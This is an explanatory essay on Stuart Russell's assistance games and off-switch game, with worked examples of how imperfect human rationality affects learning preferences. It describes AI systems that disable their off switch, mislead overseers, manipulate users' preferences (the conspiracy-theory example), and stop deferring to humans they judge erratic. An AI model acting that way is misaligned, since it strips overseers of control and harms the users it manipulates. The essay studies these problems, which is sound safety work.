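# Stuart Russell on imperfect human rationality and assistance games

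## What does Russell propose, and how does an assistance game work?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that AI researchers have been building the wrong kind of machine. He proposes machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but start out not knowing them, and learn about them from what people do. He and his colleagues have expressed this idea mathematically as a game between one human and one robot, which he calls an assistance game. Because people are hurried, habitual and emotional, their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want, and much of the debate is about how far this undermines the proposal.

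### The standard model

Most AI follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. Control engineers do the same when they minimise a cost function, and statisticians when they minimise a loss. Russell grants on page 10 that this approach is extremely powerful, but objects that people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960, after watching a program learn to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. The traditional example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

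Social media is a modern example. Designers build recommendation algorithms to get clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by showing people things they like, or by gradually changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Nothing in the objective rules out the second method.

While machines were weak, a wrong objective did limited harm, because somebody could switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again. On page 172 Russell argues that this remedy fails as machines become more capable. For a machine that plans well enough, a person reaching for the off switch is an obstacle, and the best plan may include disabling the switch, gathering resources or misleading the people in charge, even if the machine has no malice or consciousness.

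### Three principles, and what counts as a preference

Russell sets out his alternative on page 173 as three principles, meant to guide researchers and not as laws for a machine to obey. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. Second, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Third, its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell repeats all three in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and justifies them on the grounds that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs, so the machine has to respond to those values "whatever they are".

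The uncertainty in the second principle is what distinguishes the proposal from the standard model. If a machine is certain of its objective, a person shouting "stop" tells it nothing about what to do. If it is uncertain, the shout is evidence that it has the objective wrong, and it has a reason to stop. (Russell works this argument out in a separate game about an off switch.)

By "preferences" Russell means the way a person would rank entire future lives. He imagines you watching two films, each showing a life you might lead, in such detail that watching is as good as living it. He supposes on page 26 that "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference". The ranking that such comparisons would produce covers everything the person cares about, including other people's lives. It is that person's own ranking, and Russell is not proposing to replace it with an ideal set of values that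 he has chosen.

This test leaves out the difficulty of working out which actions lead to which film. Russell thinks nobody does that well, given that people cannot even find the right moves on a chessboard. So he can hold that people act irrationally and also that an adult has roughly consistent preferences. He admits that even this is an idealisation, since nobody is born with their adult preferences. He also makes a weaker claim, that to avoid catastrophe it is enough that adults would recognise a catastrophic future if they saw it in full. Where preferences are inconsistent, he thinks a machine can satisfy only the consistent part. Someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage will always prefer another pizza to the one they get, but a robot can at least make sure they get a pizza.

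Russell does not expect a machine to finish learning all this. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI called off the model's release in September 2026 after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* that October. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called building perfectly aligned machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal. He said he regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014, and he rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run. He also wanted governments to certify models before release, as they certify airliners. His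 view fits the second principle well enough, since that principle relies on the machine being uncertain about people's preferences, although the headline makes it sound like a retreat.

### Learning what someone wants by watching

Russell's proposal starts from inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a machine to behave in ways that earn a reward. In 1997 Russell and two biologists at Berkeley wanted to train a simulated insect that way, but got stuck because nobody knew what reward a real cockroach was pursuing. Russell realised that they needed to reverse the problem and infer the reward from the behaviour, which they already had.

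In one version of the method, the observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities as it sees more behaviour. Russell's examples feature a human called Harriet and a robot called Robbie. An airline gives Harriet a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. If she cared much about sitting on the aisle, she would probably have checked, so Robbie should now think it more likely that she is indifferent or likes the window. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues used IRL to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Their algorithm inferred what the human pilot was trying to do instead of copying the pilot's control movements, and it flew better than the pilot.

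Russell describes two shortcomings of IRL as a way of building helpful machines (pages 192–193). The first is that the robot adopts the reward it has learned as its own. This is fine for flying helicopters, but a robot that watches Russell's mornings should learn to fetch him coffee, not to pursue coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot record the preference as Russell's. The second shortcoming is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there, but a surgeon teaching a robot would slow down, explain each step and point out the incisions that go too deep. An IRL algorithm would misread this behavior because it makes no sense for a surgeon operating alone.

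### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person and the robot players in a single game. Russell was one of the four authors, and "assistance game" is his later name for what they called a CIRL game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for the human, aᴴ, and another for the robot, aᴿ;
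- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for the human's preferences and stays fixed throughout;
- a prior, P₀(s₀, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. They aim to maximize the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

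The shared reward deals with both shortcomings of IRL. The robot earns reward when the human gets coffee and has no other use for coffee. The human's total reward depends on what the robot does later, so she gains by teaching it, even though teaching isn't a separate goal in the game. Researchers still use essentially this definition. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out a peculiarity of it: what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

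Games in which players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives the human a rule in advance that assigns an action to each possible value of θ. The coordinator then faces a planning problem for a single agent under partial observation (a POMDP), whose hidden state is the pair of s and θ. An optimal robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. The reduced problem can still be large, because the coordinator is choosing among whole rules. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that nobody can program a person to follow the chosen rule.

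### The paperclip game

In Russell's smallest example, on pages 194 to 196, Harriet and Robbie make one move each. Harriet values a paperclip at v dollars and a staple at 1 − v dollars. At the start, Robbie treats every v between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose v is 0.45. If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. When Robbie is watching, her choice also gives Robbie evidence about her preferences. But how Robbie should interpret that choice depends on how she chooses, and how she should choose depends on how Robbie will interpret it. Russell resolves this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

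His note on page 316 finds one by improving each strategy in turn. Begin with a Harriet who ignores Robbie and makes whatever she values most. If Robbie sees two paperclips, v must lie between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.50 dollars on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. Two staples call for 90 staples by the same reasoning, and one of each calls for 50 of each. Now keep Robbie's replies fixed and add up what each of Harriet's options brings her, counting both players' output in dollars:

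| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value | If v = 0.45 | If v = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − v) | 50.60 | 18.40 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92v | 41.40 | 73.60 |

Two staples beat one of each only if 92(1 − v) is more than 51, so v must be below 41/92, or about 44.6 cents. Two paperclips are best when v is above 51/92, or about 55.4 cents. In between, Harriet should make one of each. Robbie's best replies to this new strategy are the same as before, so the process stops. At 45 cents, by making one of each instead of two staples, Harriet gives up 10 cents on her own turn and gains 50 cents on Robbie's turn.

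Robbie learns only which of three ranges v falls in, not its exact value. Russell says this is enough for Robbie to act just as it would if it knew v exactly, which is very nearly right. The exceptions are when v is between about 44.44 and 44.57 cents, or in the matching narrow range above 55. There, a fully informed Robbie would make 50 of each item, but in the equilibrium Robbie makes 90 of one, which costs Harriet at most 11 cents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues close their paper by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but a robot can evidently be useful well before it converges.

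The solution requires Harriet to play correctly, as Russell states on page 196. Suppose she values paperclips at 80 cents each but makes two staples by mistake. Robbie then makes 90 more staples, and she ends up with $18.40 worth of stationery instead of $73.60.

Harriet could also end up with 18.40 dollars without making a mistake. The reverse code also meets Russell's definition of an equilibrium, although he writes that the game has only one: Harriet makes two staples to signal that she likes paperclips, and Robbie responds by making 90 paperclips. If a paperclip is worth 80 cents to her, she gets 72.40 dollars, a little less than with the usual code, and neither player gains by abandoning the reverse code alone. But if Harriet uses the reverse code while Robbie expects the usual one, she gets only 18.40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this kind of coordination problem to later work.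 Their optimal pair of policies is the best that two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ.

### Does teaching beat showing?

The gain from teaching in the paperclip game is 40 cents on 51 dollars. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a larger case in simulation. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts again from a random position and collects reward on its own. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 features in one version and 10 in the other, and θ is the list of weights. The robot always learns by the same IRL method.

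The demonstrator was either an expert, which collected as much reward as it could, or a teacher, which chose the path with the highest reward minus a penalty. The penalty grew as the features along the path departed from those the robot would expect under the true θ. In one run, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides that spot's location. The teacher visited both good areas.

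Each condition used 500 random settings of θ, the same ones for both demonstrators. Teaching did better on all three measures, with F above 962 and p below .0001 on each. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The other two compared the estimate directly with the true θ.

Those statistics establish that the difference is reliable, but not that it is large. No people took part; both demonstrators were programs that knew θ exactly, and the teacher's method was designed around how the robot learned. The experiment therefore supports a claim about incentives, that someone who knows what she wants and how her pupil learns should not simply perform the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to discover this for themselves, but the simulation could not test that.

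### Allowing for mistakes

Russell acknowledges that in this chapter "we will typically be assuming a rational human" (p. 189) when modelling Harriet. He compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is rigid. No real beam is rigid, but under small forces it bends so little that the calculation still holds. Under heavy compression, a slight bend produces more bending, and the structure can fail. Russell thinks his own assumption is probably much worse, because "humans are not even close to being rational". He reports that the results survive a certain amount of randomness in human behaviour, but says it is far from clear what happens with the complexities of real people.

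Randomness is the easiest thing to add. A machine that learns from behaviour needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences lead to actions, mistakes included. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which errors are random and become rarer as they become more costly:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the value to the person of taking action a, including its consequences, and P(a) is the probability that she takes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the formula to work by Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) explains that the number β sets how reliable the person is. When β is near zero, she chooses almost at random, and when it is larger, her choices follow Q(a) more consistently.

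If Harriet works without Robbie and values paperclips at 80 cents each, two paperclips are worth $1.60 to her, one of each is worth $1.00, and two staples are worth $0.40. With β at 2, she makes two paperclips about 72 percent of the time, one of each 22 percent, and two staples 6.5 percent. With β at 10, she makes two paperclips more than 99 percent of the time, and with β at 0, she is equally likely to choose any of the three options.

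The change matters most for what an observer can conclude from Harriet's choices. In the equilibrium of the paperclip game, an observer who sees her make two staples can rule out every paperclip value v above 44.6 cents. Under noisy rationality with β = 2, Harriet is about 11 times as likely to make two staples if she values paperclips at 20 cents as she is if she values them at 80. An observer who started with even odds between those two values should now favor 20 cents by 11 to 1, and one or two further choices could reverse that.

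Allowing for some noise can help the robot even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal their robot expected the teaching demonstrator to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects purely random behavior learns nothing from what it sees. If the robot instead expects perfection, the demonstrator can't show it which value of θ is hers, because many values share the same best path.

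Noisy rationality is still a simple description of a person. It represents reliability with a single number. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers who train models on human comparisons of the models' outputs normally keep that number fixed across all the feedback. Russell's engineer similarly replaces the rigid beam with a flexible one of uniform stiffness (p. 186). Russell points out that this beam is also imaginary, because real beams have microscopic imperfections that repeated bending can turn into cracks.

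## How does Russell describe the limits of human rationality?

On page 26 of *Human Compatible*, Russell distinguishes irrational behaviour from roughly consistent preferences. The distinction depends on his definition of "rational", which is doing the right thing, with or without calculating first. Someone whose eyelid shuts before a finger reaches the eye has acted rationally without thinking. So has a cyclist with no brakes who would rather hit a wall at ten miles an hour than at twenty. People fall short of rationality because, in most of life, they don't find the best action by either reflex or thought.

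Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, coined the term bounded rationality for decision making with limited knowledge, time and computing power. He observed that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on Simon in a long critique of approaches like Russell's. They also cite Russell's 1994 work with Devika Subramanian on bounded optimality, the study of which program would serve a machine best given its computing power. Psychologists have since developed a similar idea, resource rationality, which explains many apparent human errors as sensible uses of a limited brain.

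### Twenty trillion choices

Russell estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices about muscle movements in a lifetime. To show how hopeless searching through all the possibilities would be, he imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in the world. In a year, it could list every possible sequence of English words only up to eleven words long (p. 232). Each extra word multiplies the list by the size of the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, reaching twelve words in the same time would take a computer 100,000 times faster still.

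This rules out finding the best life by brute force. It doesn't measure how far people fall short, because a sensible person, like a sensible writer, never considers most of the sequences.

Russell's other example is Lee Sedol, a champion Go player who lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. An observer who assumed Lee was rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell concludes that Lee wanted to win but couldn't find the right move.

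Random error poorly explains Lee's losing move. Noisy rationality treats serious errors as rare, and few errors are more serious for a Go player than the move that loses the game. Lee misjudged the move's value, and how a player misjudges depends on how he thinks. AlphaGo performed millions or billions of units of computation for each move. Russell guesses on page 91 that Lee performed at most a few thousand, but of many more kinds. Lee could divide the board into smaller contests, set a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, and dismiss whole classes of moves because they failed to answer a threat. If the winning move belonged to a class he had dismissed, he would never have considered it.

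A machine therefore needs some information about how Lee thinks to learn from his play. Children can learn values from their parents more easily, because a child can ask what it would have to want to act as its mother does. A machine has no human mind to use in this way, and Russell doubts that it will soon have a complete model of one. He suggests starting with the main ways people depart from rationality.

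### Life inside a subroutine

Russell estimates that a PhD takes a trillion actions (p. 87), about a twentieth of his figure for a lifetime. People manage this by nesting tasks inside larger tasks instead of planning each muscle movement. Language and culture supply a library of ready-made units, such as applying for a visa or buying a plane ticket, each of which may cover millions of movements. Someone planning a summer of archaeology in Nepal then needs to think about only a dozen or so steps. The library grows over time. In 1910, getting a seat on an aeroplane took research, letters and negotiation with the pioneers of flight.

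Plans also get vaguer the further ahead they reach. While writing this passage, Russell was ready to type the next few words. His next plans were lunch and the World Cup final, and after those he had only a rough intention to return to Berkeley, teach a course and finish the book.

This arrangement makes long plans possible, but it also narrows what people consider. Russell calls the nested tasks "subroutines", after the self-contained pieces of a computer program, and describes being inside one as he writes (pp. 233-234). He can choose how to finish his sentence, but it never occurs to him to abandon it for an online rap course, or to burn down his house and claim the insurance. Some of the options he overlooks might be better than what he is doing.

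An observer who ignores this will mistake a commitment for a preference. Suppose Harriet is in the fourth year of a doctorate and spends three Saturdays formatting footnotes while her friends are at the beach. Robbie assumes that each Saturday she weighed footnotes against the beach. It starts with even odds that footnotes are worth one unit more to her than the beach or one unit less. Under noisy rationality with β = 2, each Saturday multiplies the odds in favour of footnotes by e², or about 7.4. After three Saturdays, Robbie puts the odds at about 400 to 1 that Harriet would rather format footnotes. But she made the relevant choice four years ago and never considered the beach as an option. Robbie can reasonably infer from her Saturdays that she has a thesis to finish, but very little about how much she likes the beach.

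Random errors tend to average out as an observer sees more behaviour, but in this case observing more Saturdays only makes Robbie more confident in a false belief. A better version of Robbie would offer to do the footnotes.

Russell concludes that a machine must learn which subroutine a person is in, what she is trying to achieve within it, and how that relates to her long-term preferences. The hierarchy varies between cultures and individuals, and he presents mapping it as a research question without offering a method for answering it. Commitments can also be hard to distinguish from preferences, since Harriet may care about finishing what she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual reward functions have trouble expressing a wish to keep a promise, because they score each moment separately and the promise was made in the past. To express such a wish, the designer has to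 include the relevant history in the description of the present state.

### Anger as error and as evidence

Emotions also drive much of what people do. Russell thinks some of them, such as love and gratitude, partly constitute a person's preferences, so acting on them can be rational even without much deliberation. Others lead to actions that people regret at once. In his example, an angry and frustrated Harriet slaps Alice, a stubborn ten-year-old. Robbie the robot should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control rather than infer that Harriet likes hurting children.

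In another example, Alice refuses to do her homework and Harriet is furious, because she wants Alice to do well at school and have a better chance in life than Harriet had. Here the anger is good evidence of what Harriet wants.

If Robbie corrected for anger by treating everything Harriet did in a temper as close to random, it would avoid the mistake about the slap but would learn nothing from her fury about the homework. To get both right, Robbie needs to know what makes people angry, how anger develops and what it leads them to do. Russell notes that machines are at a disadvantage here too, because they can't imagine an experience and see how it would make them feel. He hopes for rudimentary models of emotion that avoid the worst errors (p. 235).

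### Does Harriet know what she wants?

In all these cases Russell assumes that Harriet or Lee wants something definite. On page 235 he asks whether people really have preferences, and the first difficulty he raises is that they often don't know what they want. He had deliberately never eaten durian, a fruit that some people think the most delicious in the world and others compare to sewage. He couldn't find out whether he would like it just by thinking. Tasting it would tell him, and comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers might also. He may also be unsure which of two Go positions he prefers, but here because he can't work out where each one leads.

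Most real choices involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a careers adviser asks a school leaver whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. She may not know how she feels about coal dust, she can't work out how she would make the best of either career, and she doesn't know whether the local mine will stay open. Her answer is only indirect evidence of her preferences, which is why Russell defines preferences over whole lives. Harriet may even be wrong about what she likes. She might avoid durian for years and then love it when someone slips it into her fruit salad, and Robbie could know she would love it before she does.

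Researchers often skip this caution. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values. Typically, people or other models compared two outputs and picked the better one. Smart and colleagues found the papers by starting from four well-known works on training models from human feedback, so a high figure was to be expected. Still, a quick choice between two outputs resembles the careers adviser's question much more than it resembles the choice between Russell's two films.

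Russell insists that the films would produce an answer, "based on who you are now", just as there is already an answer to whether you will like durian. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, arguing that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes fail to. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small bonus on one side would decide her choice, and it may well not.

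Russell's test allows only two responses, a preference or indifference, so it excludes a woman who has not yet formed a view about which of two countries is better. His example of circular pizza preferences doesn't cover her case, because she has too few preferences rather than too many. He could reply that she only lacks information and that two complete films of her possible lives would settle the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences turned out to be incomplete, but no experiment can show anyone two entire lives. The practical worry they raise applies whoever is right about the films, because a machine built to have a complete ranking may steer her towards one country before she has formed any view.

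### Sixty seconds or ninety

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised a different doubt by proposing that each person has two selves who want different things. The experiencing self lives through each moment, and the remembering self looks back and makes the decisions. In the experiment that Russell describes on pages 238 and 239, people put a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. One lasted 60 seconds at 14 degrees Celsius. The other began the same way but added 30 seconds at 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. Participants did both trials, in either order, seven minutes apart, and then chose which to repeat. The great majority chose the longer one.

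Suppose the discomfort is 10 units per second at 14 degrees and 9 at 15 degrees. The short trial then totals 600 units and the long one 870, so the experiencing self should prefer the short one. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember mainly the worst moment and the last one, and largely ignore duration. The average of those two moments is 10 for the short trial and 9.5 for the long one, so the long one seems better in memory.

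Kahneman called the choice a mistake, though he also wrote that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell leans towards the second view. Logic doesn't require Harriet to judge an experience by adding up its moments. She may prefer one moment worth 40 and four worth nothing to five moments worth 10 each, even though the total is lower. The memory of a wedding day can sustain someone through years of drudgery, and the remembering self can judge what she will remember better than the experiencing self can.

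This is a fair answer to the claim that the participants were irrational, but it creates a problem for Russell's assistance game, which scores outcomes by a discounted sum of rewards. Russell says mathematicians adopted that form for convenience. To represent a Harriet who judges by peaks and endings, a designer would have to include her memories in the state. The experiment also closely resembles the two films on a small scale. The participants lived through both options in full and then said from memory which they preferred. Anyone who had watched two whole lives would also have to answer from memory, and the answer might depend on how each film ended.

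### When preferences change

Russell distinguishes updating a preference from changing it (pp. 241–242). Harriet updates her preference when she tastes durian and learns something that was already true of her. A change comes from something other than evidence about what she wants, such as drugs or brain surgery in the extreme case.

When people's preferences change, it's unclear which ones should count. People's views about end-of-life treatment often shift dramatically once they are seriously ill, and doctors have to decide whether to follow the earlier wishes or the later ones. Ulysses decided in advance, having his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said while the Sirens sang. It's also hard to see why anyone would choose to change their preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, she has no reason to undergo something that will make her choose B.

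A machine might have a reason to change a person's preferences, since some are easier to satisfy than others. Russell doesn't think a ban on influence would work, because any useful robot will affect what people want. He suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, their views about which processes of preference change are acceptable. Someone might welcome changes brought about by travel, debate or solitary reflection without knowing what those changes will be. In his view, wanting to want less cake is different, because a person who says that already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on it.

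He returned to the problem with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their simplest example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A machine that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment breaks even after two theories, so if it can show him three or more, its best plan is to convert him.

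Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case. But if he began as a believer, the machine would keep him one and draw him back if he lost interest. A much stricter rule lets the machine act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences Bob might have. Under that rule, the machine does nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either risked unwanted influence or made the machine too cautious to be much use.

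Their result challenges Russell's claim in *Human Compatible* (p. 241) that his principles "accommodate such changes in a natural way" because machines would follow people's current preferences. Making the machine uncertain about Bob's preferences doesn't solve the problem, which remained even when Carroll and colleagues assumed that the machine knew all his possible preferences and how they would change. However, their model cannot directly express meta-preferences, so it leaves Russell's own suggestion untested. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same objection to any system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, since such a system can succeed by influencing what they want.

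### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some critics object to making the satisfaction of preferences a machine's goal, even when the machine can learn those preferences correctly. Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a hostile review of the book in *Nature*, complained that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving one's objectives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that utility theory offers guidance on how to pursue what one wants but very little on what is worth wanting.

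Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it "far from obvious" that AI should follow human preferences, given that some people are sadists. Russell answers that the robot Robbie could give sadistic preferences little or no weight. He is less sure about envy (p. 231), because someone who cares a lot about another person but also envies them can be hard to tell from someone who cares a little and feels no envy. This answer partly supports the critics' point, because Robbie needs a standard for deciding which preferences to discount, and that standard can't simply be whatever people happen to prefer.

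Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a general-purpose AI to meet such standards, specifically those of a good assistant, as worked out and agreed by the people it affects. A good assistant isn't certain what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They credit the assistance game for the idea that the assistant should be uncertain. They are less fair to Russell when they cite him for treating purely self-regarding preferences as the target, since his preferences explicitly include concern for other people. Their assistant would still have to learn what each user wants, so it would face the same problems that Lee's losing move and Harriet's footnotes pose for Robbie.

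Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust negotiation to replace them. They argue that people with bad values would bring those values to the negotiation, and that even coherent preferences often damage the societies that hold them. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to local values only within those limits. Some of their evidence fits Russell's view. People say they want accurate answers and then reward flattering ones, which he could describe as failing to act on a preference for accuracy. Kazeev and Phan defend the limits by arguing that people would want them on reflection, which also appeals to what people prefer. The claim about damaged societies is harder to reconcile with Russell's view, because it concerns people who know what they want and get it.

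## Will the machine still accept being switched off when people make mistakes?

A machine that misreads people will sometimes be about to do something they would hate, so it matters whether they can stop it. Russell calls the off switch the core of the control problem (p. 196), because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine unsure of human preferences can have a reason not to disable its off switch. Russell co-wrote the paper, and his book illustrates the result with an example about a hotel.

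Robbie, now Harriet's personal assistant, is considering booking her into an expensive hotel (pp. 197–199). It doesn't know how much she will like the hotel or mind the price, and treats every net value from −40 to +60 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Dropping the matter, which in this game counts as Robbie switching itself off, is worth 0. Robbie can also explain the plan and wait for Harriet to either approve it or switch Robbie off. There is a 60 percent chance that the booking's net value to her is positive, in which case it averages 30 and she lets Robbie go ahead. Otherwise she switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Robbie prefers to wait.

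Russell's note 14 proves the general case. Let P(u) be Robbie's probability density for the plan's value to Harriet, u, and split the expected value into two parts:

- G, the contribution of good outcomes: the integral of u P(u) over all u above 0;
- L, the size of the contribution of bad outcomes: the integral of −u P(u) over all u below 0.

G is the expected gain from the cases where Harriet likes the plan, and L is the expected loss from the cases where she dislikes it. Acting at once is worth G − L, while waiting for Harriet's decision is worth G because she vetoes every bad outcome. Waiting is therefore never worse, and the two are equal only if L is zero, meaning that Robbie is already sure Harriet won't dislike the plan. For the hotel, G is 18 and L is 8, so acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 18.

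This is a version of a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Robbie could have booked or not booked without any help. Harriet contributes the knowledge of which to do, and that knowledge is worth L. If asking takes up her valuable time, Robbie should ask only when that time is worth less than L.

### When Harriet gets it wrong

Russell then allows Harriet to make mistakes, but he gives no figures. Suppose that in his example she decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, which is more than 10 as long as e is below 8/26. Robbie will therefore still wait for Harriet if she is wrong less than about 31 percent of the time.

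When Robbie is more confident that acting is right, it tolerates far fewer mistakes from Harriet. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a case where the value of a booking lies between −10 and +90. Booking at once is worth 40 and waiting for a perfect Harriet is worth 40.5, so Robbie stops waiting once her error rate passes about 1.2 percent. Whenever Robbie expects acting to do more good than harm, the limit is L/(G + L), where G is the value of waiting for a perfect Harriet (here 40.5) and L is the difference between that and the value of acting at once (here 0.5).

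Both limits assume that Harriet has the same probability, e, of picking the option that is worse for her, whether the stakes are high or low. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and distributions of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. But in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the irrational human in the 2017 paper minimises her own utility, which is hardly realistic.

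Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used noisy rationality instead, so their human seldom makes expensive mistakes. Putting that kind of Harriet into both versions of the hotel example raises the limits:

| Value to Harriet | Book at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, error rate e | Limit if errors ignore the stakes | Limit on average error rate under noisy rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26e | 31% | about 36% |
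| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% | about 8% |

The second row changes most, because a noisily rational Harriet almost never turns down a hotel worth 80 to her. Which column applies depends on why she makes mistakes. A bad phone line garbles "yes" and "no" regardless of the stakes, while carelessness mostly affects choices that hardly matter. Neither column describes Lee Sedol's losing move, where the stakes were high and the position was too hard for him.

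For a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an exact expression for the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply Harriet's chance of approving the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely Harriet's decisions follow her interests. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch operated at random. When the robot is certain of her preferences, it waits for her decision only if she is perfectly rational.

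Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Russell accepts that the more erratic Harriet is, the less Robbie will defer to her, and says that "this is as it should be" (p. 200). If Robbie is a self-driving car and Harriet is its naughty two-year-old passenger, it shouldn't let her switch it off in the middle of the freeway. That is plainly right for a toddler, but Robbie would apply the same rule to an adult whose judgement it rated poorly, and its rating could be wrong.

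A person can get a low rating because she has no preference. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, since she may choose differently each time. Robbie could therefore stop deferring to the woman choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom. To avoid this, the robot has to let her say that she can't choose.

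An earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), introduced their version of the game, in which the person sends the robot her preferences among possible actions and the robot estimates her utilities from them. One of their examples is a shop worker deciding whether to refund a customer. They prove that if the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. For two kinds of bounded rationality, they prove that the robot can do so only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities, so a model that outputs a single best estimate isn't enough. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, as the 1.2 percent limit already suggests.

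### Hearing "no" and booking anyway

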